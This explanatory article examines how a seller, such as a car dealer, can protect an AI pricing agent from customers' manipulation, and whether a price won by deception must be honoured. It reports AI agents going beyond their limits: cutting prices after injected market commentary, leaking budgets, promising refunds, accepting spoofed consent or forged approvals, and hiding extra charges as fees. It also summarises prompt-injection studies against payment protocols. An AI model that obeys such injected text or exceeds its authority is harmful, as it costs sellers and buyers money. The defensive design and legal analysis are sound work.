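A customer can push the agent's price down without arguing with it. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which language models set prices for two or three competing firms. The attacker could change only how a rival's agent received its market information, for instance by writing prices in cents, listing competitors in a different order or adding a sentence about weak demand. None of these changes included an instruction about what to charge, and the sentence about demand added no information because the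 agent already had the demand figures.

Lee and Park scored each market with

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the firms' average profit, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if they acted as one monopoly. A score of 0 therefore means normal competition, and a negative score means that the firms earned less than that. The sentence about weak demand took GPT-4o's market from 0.61 to −1.88 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.72 to −0.41. Changes of format or order did less in these two, and for some smaller models they actually raised profits.

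One of the two defences resembled a price floor. The prompt included instructions not to price below cost, to stay within a set range and to change the price by at most 15% a round. Code then corrected any price that broke these limits. Under the same attack, four small open models scored between −2.47 and −3.95 without this defence and between −1.70 and −1.89 with it. Zero profit corresponds to a score of about −1.94 under the study's demand formula, so the limits kept the firms from losing money on average but left them with hardly any profit.

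Haiku did worse with the defence (−1.09) than without it (−0.41). Lee and Park didn't test the prompt and the code separately, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Their other defence, deleting the commentary before the agent read it, brought Haiku back to 0.59. A dealer could do something similar by having a program set the price from sales records alone, though the program would then miss any real news about demand.

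These agents set prices in a simulated market and did not haggle with customers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to negotiations, but the mechanism might. A customer who convinces the dealer's agent that nobody is buying used cars this month still can't get the car for $18,400, which is below the limit, but may well get it for $18,500.

### A floor that leaks

Customers can push the price down more easily if they know the floor. A floor in the system prompt can leak through an injection, like the one that extracted opponents' limits in the MIT contest. It can also leak without one. Zhu and colleagues told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price.

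When code enforces the floor, the dealer can leave it out of the prompt. The model can't reveal a number it has never received, but a customer can still infer the floor from the tool's errors. If the floor is a multiple of $100 from $17,000 to $20,000, there are 31 possibilities, and a customer can identify the right one by getting the agent to try five well-chosen prices, without having to accept any of the quotes that succeed.

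The dealer could limit the number of quotes per customer, or have the tool return its current best offer for any price it rejects. The second option again has a program choose the price instead of the model.

### Refunds, extras and promises

A floor on the quote doesn't limit what the dealer gives away afterwards. Suppose the customer buys the car for $18,500, then gets a $500 refund for the tyres, $800 worth of winter wheels and free delivery worth $300. Each concession may be within its own limit, but the dealer has in effect sold the car for $16,900. Something like this happened at Anthropic's shop, where refunds tripled after its AI chief executive cut the discounts.

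*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes the general problem: a workflow can pass every individual check and still break the policy. Its examples come from regulated businesses such as insurance, and two of its four categories are "Threshold Laundering" and "Cumulative Sum Violation". For a dealer, the remedy is to check the total:

price − refunds − credits − value of free extras ≥ *F*

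The code has to run this check at the time of sale and before every later refund. The sum should also include any overpayment on a trade-in, since paying $2,000 too much for the customer's old car is the same as taking $2,000 off the new one. Refunds that the law requires should still go through, so the dealer needs a separate rule for them.

The model can also promise a customer something that the tools would block. Kang and colleagues note that their check doesn't cover an agent that promises a refund without calling the refund tool. IBM's *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* describes a last stage that filters the agent's final response, and a dealer could use such a filter to hold back any message with a dollar amount that doesn't match a stored quote. This would catch "$17,000" but probably not "half price" or "the same deal your brother got". It works better if the program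 inserts the price and the model writes only the words around it, but the model could still offer free wheels.

A floor in a quote tool would not have changed a word of the Watsonville chatbot's one-dollar promise.

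## How can a seller verify that an approval is real?

A seller can verify an approval by having its own system look up a record that only an authorised person can create. The agent can also read the record to know what to tell the customer, but the quote tool must check it independently before quoting below the floor price. An email, a PDF or a customer's claim of approval should only prompt a check of the record.

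### An approval for $17,200

In the car sale, suppose the customer offers $17,200, which is $1,300 under the floor. The agent's request for an exception appears in the sales manager's own account. The manager logs in and approves the price for this customer, this car and this quote, until 17:00 and for one use. The dealer's system writes an approval record, and the quote tool checks each field:

| Field | In the record | What the quote tool compares it with |
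|---|---|---|
| Approver | Sales manager | The dealer's list of approvers and their limits |
| Price | $17,200 | The price the agent proposes, which must not be lower |
| Customer | Account number | The account logged in to the chat |
| Car | Stock number | The car on the quote |
| Quote | Quote number | The quote the tool is about to issue |
| Valid until | 17:00 | The clock on the dealer's server |
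| Uses left | 1 | Must be 1, and the tool then sets it to 0 |

If any check fails, the tool rejects any price below $18,500. The agent supplies only the price and the quote number, and everything else comes from the dealer's systems.

If a customer pastes in a forged approval for $15,000, with letterhead and a signature, the tool searches for a record attached to her quote and finds none. It doesn't matter how convincing the forgery looks. Even someone who had stolen the manager's password couldn't create the record, because the system won't write an approval below the manager's limit of $17,000.

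A genuine approval is harder to deal with. The first customer might send her approval number to a friend who wants the same car. The record exists, the price is right and it isn't yet 17:00, but the tool rejects the approval because the friend is logged in to a different account. The tool also rejects it if the first customer comes back herself at 17:20. Even if she convinces the agent that it is still 16:50, the tool reads the time from the server.

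To ensure that each approval is used only once, the tool has to check the record and mark it as used in one step, which ordinary databases can do. If these were separate steps, a customer could ask for the discount in two browser windows at once, and both requests would pass if the tool checked them before updating the record. The agent must also have no permission to write approval records. Otherwise a customer who convinced it that the manager had said yes could get it to create the missing record.

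This design turns away some honest customers, at least for a few minutes, when the manager has approved a price by phone without recording it. Out-of-band verification solves this by checking a claim through a channel that the person making it doesn't control. The dealer's system sends a request to the manager's account, never to a phone number or address from the chat. The request should ask the manager to approve $17,200 for this customer now, because a manager asked only "Is this email yours?" might say yes without checking the price.

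### When the approval comes from another company

The dealer can't always look up a record, because the approval may come from a company whose database it can't read. Suppose the car's manufacturer will pay $1,000 towards a sale if its regional office agrees. The office can attach a digital signature to its approval. It holds a private key, *sk*, which it keeps secret, and gives the dealer a matching public key, *pk*. For an approval *m*, the office calculates

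σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

and the dealer's program calculates Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which comes out true only if someone with the private key signed exactly that text. Changing one digit of the price makes the check fail. The customer could even deliver the file herself, since she can't alter it without breaking the signature. But the dealer must get the public key from the manufacturer directly, because a forger could send a false approval together with a key that matches it.

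The signed text still needs all the fields in the dealer's own record, because a signature on "$1,000 off approved" would be just as valid for the next customer. A signature also doesn't show whether the approval has already been used or whether the manufacturer has withdrawn it. The dealer therefore has to keep a list of used approvals and either accept only recent ones or ask the manufacturer whether an approval is still valid.

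A signature also doesn't help if the customer deceived the person who signed. Suppose she shows the sales manager a fabricated quote from a rival dealer, and the manager approves $17,200 to match it. The approval is genuine, every field is correct and the signature verifies. Somebody would have to phone the rival to catch this. The $17,000 limit at least caps the cost of the manager's mistake.

### A procedure that the agent has to remember

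Writing the verification procedure into the agent's prompt is cheaper than building it into the dealer's systems. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) tested such procedures against attackers who kept improving. Their study was about private information, but the attackers ended up forging consent, which is close to forging an approval.

Each simulation had three agents. In one scenario, a client's agent sent details of his case to his lawyer's agent, and a pen pal's agent then tried to get them from the lawyer's agent. A separate model read the transcripts and rewrote the attacker's instructions to increase leaks, then the defender's to reduce them, and the cycle repeated.

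Zhang and Yang scored each run by its leak velocity, which also counts how fast the information got out:

*s* = (1/*K*) × Σ (1 − log *l*ᵢ / log(*l*ᵢ + 1))

where *K* is the number of private items and *l*ᵢ is the number of the defender's action that leaked item *i*. An item that leaks in the defender's first action contributes 1, one that leaks in the second about 0.37, and one that never leaks 0. The plain leak rate, the share of runs with any leak, was typically 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the opening tests.

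The table gives the average leak velocity at each stage, with GPT-4.1-mini running all the agents:

| Attacker | Defender's instructions | Five scenarios used in the search | 100 other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | General privacy advice | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Claims consent, invents urgency | General privacy advice | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Claims consent, invents urgency | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
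| Impersonates that person | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 42.2% | 32.4% |
| Impersonates that person | Check the account at every step and wait for a direct reply | 7.1% | 4.9% |

Zhang and Yang picked five scenarios that leaked little at first, so the starting figures are low. The impersonation is remarkable because the attackers sent the false consent from their own accounts. A program that compared two addresses would have caught it, and Zhang and Yang think a human would never have fallen for it.

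The final procedure works like a simple state machine. When a request arrives, the defender ignores any forwarded consent and writes directly to the person concerned. It checks which account sent each reply, and until the right account answers, it tells the requester only that it is waiting. A renewed search found no attack that did better against this procedure. By contrast, a defence that a language model wrote in one attempt leaked 1.4% at first and 46.3% once the attackers had adapted.

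But the final procedure was still only text in a prompt, so its success depended on how well the model followed it. With it, the leak velocity was 0.0% for GPT-4.1 but 16.1% for the small GPT-4.1-nano, barely below the 17.1% that GPT-4.1-nano had with the simpler confirmation rule. Qwen3-32B did worse with the final procedure (11.6%) than with the simpler rule (9.4%). More reasoning rarely helped against impersonation, because the models typically began by asserting that they had consent. Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation on GPT-5.1 in a browser with a live Outlook mailbox, and it accepted the spoofed consent in three of five attempts.

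When code enforces the approval step, the dealer's database stores the request's status as "waiting", and only an approval from the manager's logged-in account can change it. If the model wrongly concludes that the manager has agreed, the status stays the same and the quote tool blocks the quote. Code can contain mistakes too, such as OpenClaw's check of display names instead of account IDs. But a programmer can find and permanently fix such a mistake, whereas a model may follow a written procedure in one conversation and not in the next.

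The strict procedure also made the defender unhelpful. When the other agent was only chatting, the share of helpful actions fell from 93.4% to 31.2%. Adding one sentence that told the defender to deal normally with messages unrelated to private information raised it to 96.2%. In these simulations the person concerned never gave consent, so refusing was always correct. The results therefore don't show how many of a dealer's customers with real approvals would give up while they waited.

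### A manager or a second model

Somebody or something still has to decide whether to approve $17,200. A second AI model answers in seconds and costs little, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If *A* and *B* are the events that a false claim fools the agent and the approver, then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

If the agent and the approver are each fooled by 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If the approver falls for everything that fools the agent, 10% get through, the same as with no approver.

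The AI supervisor in Anthropic's Project Vend shared many of the shop agent's blind spots, and using a different model from the same company may not avoid this. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that a false factual claim in a product description could mislead shopping agents on all seventeen Google models they tested. Of the two models they tested from other companies, one was misled only 1.2% of the time. But resistance didn't correlate with vendor, price or capability, so a seller would have to test each pair of models to know whether they share a weakness.

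A human manager can use information from outside the chat, such as her memory of what she promised, but she also gets tired. If the agent sends her 60 requests a day and each takes two minutes, reviewing them takes two hours, and she will soon be tempted to click "approve" without reading. The dealer can reduce the number of requests by allowing one per customer, or by letting the agent settle small exceptions under a fixed rule. Similarly, Louck and colleagues found that their defence for buyers, which asks users to confirm spending they hadn't authorised, no longer needs the extra questions when users state a budget at the start.

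The content of the approval screen matters as much as how carefully the manager reads it. *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a hypothetical fraud in which hidden text on a website makes a shopping agent add a $100 gift card for the attacker. If the confirmation screen shows only the total, and the agent passes off the extra $100 as taxes and fees, the buyer approves it. For a car dealer, the equivalent would be an approval request for "$17,200, as discussed" that doesn't mention the free winter wheels.

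Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the dealer's records, showing the car, the list price, the floor price, the customer's account and every extra. The agent's summary can go underneath, labeled as written by the agent. Google's payment protocol similarly requires that the screen where a buyer gives consent not depend on a language model.

A second model could still be useful for screening requests if the dealer lets it refuse them or pass them to the manager, but never approve them. The manager would then have fewer hopeless requests to read, and a customer who fooled the model would only get their request sent to the manager.

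### What payment protocols sign

Payment and technology companies have been building systems that create signed records for purchases by AI agents. They mainly want to prove that a buyer authorised an agent to spend money, but in the most detailed system the seller also signs the price.

That system is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. In version 0.2, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs a checkout listing the items and the price. The buyer's agent then prepares two signed authorisations, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the buyer agreed to this purchase, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that they may pay for it. Both contain a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text of the merchant's checkout. If anyone changes the price from $17,200 to $15,000, the hash no longer matches and the merchant's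 software must reject the order.

The buyer can approve the finished checkout in person or set limits beforehand. In the second case, the agent signs for the purchase with its own key, and the merchant's code checks the purchase against the buyer's limits. These checks must run in ordinary code even if a language model handles the merchant's side of the conversation. AP2 also has rules against reuse. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of version 0.2, includes among these the requirement that each authorisation for a finished checkout work only once, much like the manager's approval of $17,200.

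In AP2, the merchant sets the price and is responsible for any discounts, so a buyer's agent can't get a cheaper car by writing a lower number into a mandate. But AP2 lets the merchant decide how to set the price. If a customer tricks the dealer's agent into agreeing to one dollar and the dealer's system signs a checkout for that amount, every later check will pass. The signature makes the dealer's position worse, because AP2's documentation says it is partly meant to stop a merchant from denying its offer later. The quote tool therefore has to check the price floor and the approval record before the dealer's system signs anything.

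The Agentic Commerce Protocol also leaves the price to the merchant. The payment company Stripe developed it jointly with OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. ChatGPT, the first AI platform to use it, collects the buyer's details and sends them to the merchant's system. The merchant then validates the order and works out delivery options and sales tax, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. The merchant can also decline any transaction. Payment goes through a token that stands in for the buyer's card details. Each token is limited to a maximum amount, an expiry time, one merchant and one checkout session, according to an explainer from the vendor Eco. Because these limits only keep the buyer from paying too much, a seller can still charge too little.

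The card networks concentrate on who the agent is and what its user wanted. In October 2025, Visa (2025) introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare. The buyer's agent signs its request, and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. Visa also uses passkeys, which are logins stored on the user's device, to confirm that an instruction to buy came from the user. In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) says that this record links the user's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. With either system, the dealer could learn that a real customer had authorised her agent to offer $17,200, but it would still need its own record to know whether the sales manager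 had accepted.

### Few purchases so far

By late 2026, companies had announced far more of this than customers were using. In December 2025, Visa reported hundreds of controlled purchases by agents and predicted that millions of consumers would buy through agents by the 2026 holiday season. In November 2026, Visa (2026) counted more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets in its readiness programme. It also opened the programme to merchants and payment firms, with over 140 participants that were still testing purchases by agents.

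According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that it was "early days" and that the numbers were not yet significant, though they were rising every week. Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay, was among the first large users of Mastercard's system. Consumer demand may grow more slowly, since a Visa survey from September 2026 found that only 23% of American consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them.

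Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test in 2026, so they had to build their own. The evidence on AP2's security therefore comes from laboratory tests.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) made the first published attempts to attack AP2 with prompt injection. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the instruction. In another test, a dishonest user got the agent to reveal a different user's data in two of ten trials. Neither attack required breaking a signature. Ten trials of one shopping task are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, but they show that the attacks can work.

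Louck and colleagues tested the cheaper Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents specify by default. In 90% of attempts, a malicious merchant's text got the agent to request another user's payment details. In 56%, the agent assembled a cart that differed from what the user had seen. In 73.3%, a single false statement about stock or how products were related made it choose a more expensive item.

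The false statement is the most relevant of these to a forged approval, because it contains no command. Louck and colleagues built a defence that ties each request for payment details to the user's own session and compares every line of the cart with the merchant's listing. It blocked the theft of payment details and the altered carts without stopping any legitimate purchase. It couldn't block the false statement, because the more expensive item really was in the listing at that price, so the defence also requires the user's confirmation. A dealer has the same problem when a sales manager approves a discount because of an invented rival quote, since the records are consistent even though the decision was bad.

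AP2's designers write in their security document, as quoted by Louck and colleagues, that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and they rely on limits in the mandates to contain the damage. But of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for a user who is present sets no such limits, so a developer who starts from that sample has to add them.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one arrangement of the system. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight and, much like the other two groups, concluded that a valid signature doesn't show that the purchase is what the user wanted.

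### Passing authority from one agent to the next

An approval may have to go beyond the quote tool. Suppose the dealer's sales agent hands the $17,200 deal to an ordering agent, which asks a delivery agent to arrange a date. Each agent needs only part of the authority.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether current software can keep an agent from exceeding its authority when an attacker fully controls what the model writes. To pass, a system must meet eight requirements. Authority must be traceable to a person, and each handover may only narrow it. Credentials must work only for the agent that received them and expire soon, and the system must replace its keys regularly. It must also be able to withdraw authority quickly, keep a log that nobody can alter undetected, and make every decision outside the model.

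LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because they provide short-lived credentials that work on only one server. However, they don't limit authority further as it passes from one agent to the next, or trace it back to a person.

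Older security standards can meet most of the requirements one at a time. But Dantuluri and Sundi say there is no standard way to combine them so that every handover produces a new credential that is narrower than the last, tied to the receiving agent, short-lived and checked outside the model. In the car sale, the ordering agent would get permission to book one order for this car at $17,200 before 17:00, and the delivery agent would get permission only to choose a date.

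They built a small program to show that this is possible. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked agent with an ordinary shared credential could perform all 8,100 actions in the system, while one with a narrowed credential could perform 1.5 on average. The program also rejected all 200,000 forged credentials, which isn't surprising because they were random or altered and made without the signing key. An attacker could still use a stolen credential by passing as the agent that owned it. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, but they say that independent work on an overlapping set of toolkits found the same lack of checks.

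Withdrawing an approval also gets harder with each handover. If the manager changes her mind at 15:00, she can cancel the record, and the quote tool's next lookup will fail. But if the ordering agent already has a credential that works without another lookup, it can still sell the car for $17,200 until 17:00.

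## Must the seller honour a price obtained by deception?

The seller probably doesn't have to honour the price if the customer knew she was deceiving the agent. A customer who honestly believed what the agent told her is in a much stronger position and can sometimes recover the difference in price.

As of autumn 2026, no court appears to have decided a case about a price won by prompt injection. The nearest ruling concerns a man suing a medical company in Connecticut, who hid text in a court filing that told any AI system reading it to rule in his favour (Paganini, 2026, *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*). The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and banned him from filing electronically. Judges may therefore treat hidden instructions as misconduct, but the ruling doesn't settle whether a seller must honour a price obtained with them. For that, a seller has to rely on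 older rules, which vary by country.

### An honest customer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could still get a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same message linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to give the reduced fare.

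In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

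Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. In British Columbia, this requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly underpaid.)

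Rivers awarded this as compensation for a misleading statement and did not decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. Suppose the car dealer's agent wrongly tells an honest customer that she can claim a $1,000 loyalty rebate after the sale, and she buys the car because of it. By Rivers's reasoning, she could recover the $1,000. If the agent instead quotes her too low a price and the dealer corrects it before she pays, she has lost very little. To get the car at the quoted price, she would have to show that she already had a contract.

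The decision doesn't bind other courts. In a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. But the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has taken a similar position. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), it tells businesses that they are responsible if their AI agent does something illegal. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it treats AI agents the same way as human ones, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*.

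A Chinese court rejected a customer's claim in December 2025, in a case with quite different facts. The customer, Liang, asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it gave him the wrong location for a campus. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that when he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

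The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the developer. It found no evidence that the developer had used the chatbot to convey an intention to pay compensation, and held that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). A car dealer would struggle to use this ruling, because it deploys its agent to tell customers what it will charge. The ruling might help if the agent gave a customer the wrong tyre size and promised $14,000 in compensation.

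### Whether software can bind the seller

In most of the United States, a dealer can't escape a contract just because no employee saw it. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act with minor variations, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, though New York has its own statute. Massachusetts's version of the main rule, the Legislature's *Section 14*, allows a person and an "electronic agent" to form a contract, and allows two electronic agents to do so without any human review.

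The uniform act lets individuals undo some of their own mistakes. A customer who means to offer $18,700 but types $187,000 can undo the error if the agent gave her no chance to correct it, she reports it promptly, and she hasn't benefited from the deal. The dealer has no matching right when its own agent makes the error, so it has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or on any security procedure the two sides had agreed to use.

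The UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on the same subject in 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person can't disown the action merely because it was unexpected.

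Article 8, which countries may leave out, adds an exception. The other party can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The guide applies this exception to systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result, as happens in most successful prompt injections. But a dealer might have trouble meeting the first condition. After so much publicity about chatbots agreeing to sell cars cheaply, a judge could decide that the dealer should have expected it.

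### Mistake, and whose knowledge counts

The dealer might first argue that the price was a mistake and that the dishonest customer knew it. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that in Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew this. English law has a similar rule. In the United States, the mistaken side can generally cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken side bore the risk of it.

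When a program makes a deal, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. The best-known decision on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a fault in its software gave the trading firm B2C2 a windfall on trades in Bitcoin and Ether. A majority of the court held Quoine liable for unilaterally reversing the trades.

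The court looked at what the programmer of B2C2's trading software knew. Quoine's defence could succeed only if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed. The court found that the programmer had no actual knowledge of a mistake.

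According to Asia Law Network, the court also rejected Quoine's claim of mistake because it regarded the mistake as a wrong assumption about how the platform worked, rather than a mistake about the terms. It held that Quoine should have programmed suitable limits. A customer in Singapore could make the same argument against a car dealer that wrongly assumed its agent would keep to the floor price.

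If the customer types the messages herself, the court only has to ask what she knew. *Quoine* matters more if she uses a buying agent. The court's reasoning relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, so that it did only what its programmer had set it to do. A language model, however, can produce a forged approval that its user never asked for or saw. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* treats non-deterministic systems as a separate problem for the Singapore rule. *Quoine* doesn't settle whether a customer could keep a fraudulent discount because she hadn't read her agent's messages, though it would be odd if she could.

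### Fraud and missing authority

Fraudulent misrepresentation is a knowingly false statement that leads someone to enter a contract. In England and the United States, the deceived party can usually cancel the contract and may be able to claim damages. The dealer would have to explain who was deceived, since no employee read the message. If the law treats the agent's acceptance as the dealer's own, it would make sense to treat a lie told to the agent as one told to the dealer, but courts would have to confirm this.

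The dealer could also argue that the agent had no authority to sell at that price. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, English and US law can bind a business to an unauthorised deal if the business's own conduct made its representative appear to have authority. The doctrine doesn't protect a buyer who knew or should have known that the authority was missing. It was made for human representatives. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) notes that chatbots may not be agents in the formal sense, because they aren't legal persons, but suggests that agency law may still be a natural way to analyse the question.

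### The one-dollar car

The California dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for a dollar would have had a strong case for refusing the sale. The price alone is good evidence that the buyer knew something was wrong, so the dealer could argue mistake and lack of authority. McDermott Will & Emery consider it unreasonable for a buyer who had manipulated the chatbot with prompts to think it was still an approved way to buy a car.

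Fraud would be harder to show, because the buyer told the chatbot how to answer but doesn't seem to have lied to it about any fact. His best reply would be that the dealer took the risk by putting an unrestricted chatbot on its website, but I doubt this would get him a Tahoe. The answer is less clear if the price had been the full sticker price, and McDermott Will & Emery say only that the chatbot could "maybe" have formed a valid contract in that case.

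### A forged email from the manager

Now suppose the customer uses an email forged in the sales manager's name to buy the $20,000 car for $17,000. Fraud is the dealer's best argument, because she got the lower price by making a statement she knew was false. She also can't claim that the agent appeared to have authority, since she knew the manager had never approved the sale.

Mistake is a weaker argument here than it was for the one-dollar car. The $17,000 quote was intentional, so the dealer's mistake was about the approval rather than the price.

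The dealer also has more to prove. A price of $17,000 doesn't by itself show that the customer was dishonest, so the dealer has to show that the email is false and that she knew it. If a dishonest salesperson sent her the email and she believed it, she did not commit the fraud. The dealer may then have to honour the price and take the matter up with its salesperson.

### An 80% discount won by flattery

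The hardest case is the British customer who talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. The owner says the customer used praise and an imaginary order. Neither is a false statement of fact, so the shop would have little basis for alleging fraud unless he lied about something else.

Hinojosa analyses the dispute under apparent authority, which depends less on the owner's private limits on the chatbot than on what the customer could reasonably believe. Most people would doubt that a small shop sells goods for a fifth of their price. This customer had another reason for doubt, because the checkout had rejected his code before he wrote it in the order comments. The shop could use the same facts to argue that he knew there was a mistake.

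The shop would have a much weaker case if the customer had stopped at the chatbot's first offer of 25% off, which is an ordinary sale discount. The law doesn't set a percentage at which a discount becomes too good to believe.

Even a sympathetic judge might not award him the discount. In English law, a customer's order is usually an offer that the shop can still refuse, and this shop cancelled the order and refunded his deposit. If he claimed for a misleading statement instead, as Moffatt did, he would normally get back what he had lost by relying on it, which may be close to nothing after the refund.

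### Terms, confirmations and logs

A seller can avoid many of these disputes by stating in advance when a price becomes binding. For example, the dealer could say on its chat page that prices in the conversation are provisional and that it is bound only when its system issues a numbered quote and the customer accepts it. Customers should see this before they start haggling, because a term they first see after agreeing a price may not be part of the contract.

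The dealer also has to produce its terms. Air Canada relied on conditions in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected the defence. Even the full text might not have been enough. Low, replying to Hedley, wondered whether the tariff contained an entire-agreement clause, which limits a contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a Canadian consumer.

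Consumer law limits these terms. In the UK and the EU, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. UK businesses also mustn't mislead customers about what an AI agent can do, and the regulator can fine them up to 10% of global turnover for breaching consumer law, according to TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*. A dealer that advertises an agent to negotiate prices, then disclaims every price it quotes in small print, risks breaching consumer law. A clear statement that the quote makes the price final is much easier to defend.

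Businesses have more freedom in contracts with each other. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for companies that trade through automated systems. The European Law Institute hasn't approved the draft. Under one option, a company is bound by an "unexpected outcome" unless it promptly notifies the other side.

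The draft offers several definitions of an unexpected outcome. Suppose the dealer regularly sells cars to a rental company. If the definition refers to limits written in their contract, the dealer may have to reveal its floor price. Another definition refers to limits each company sets in its own system, so the dealer could keep its floor price secret. But the rental company might reasonably object if the dealer could then cancel a deal by citing that secret price.

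A dealer's terms may also be its best protection against customers' software. In August 2026, a US Ninth Circuit ruling made it harder to bring computer-access claims against AI agents that work through a customer's own account and device. Retailers can still enforce their website terms and bring other contract and tort claims, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

Before the sale, the dealer's system should show the customer the car, the final price and any extras, and ask her to accept them. The terms can then refer to this confirmation step. Under the US uniform act, giving her this chance to correct an error also stops her from later using the act's special rule to undo a typing mistake. If the price is wrong, the dealer should withdraw it as soon as it notices the error, preferably before she has paid or sold her old car.

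The dealer should keep the whole conversation, any files the customer uploaded, the tool calls and their results, the approval record and the version of the terms she saw. Without the uploaded file, it may not be able to prove that an email was forged. A complete log can also help the customer by showing that she asked an honest question and got a clear answer. The dealer shouldn't count on gaps in its records to protect it. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way.
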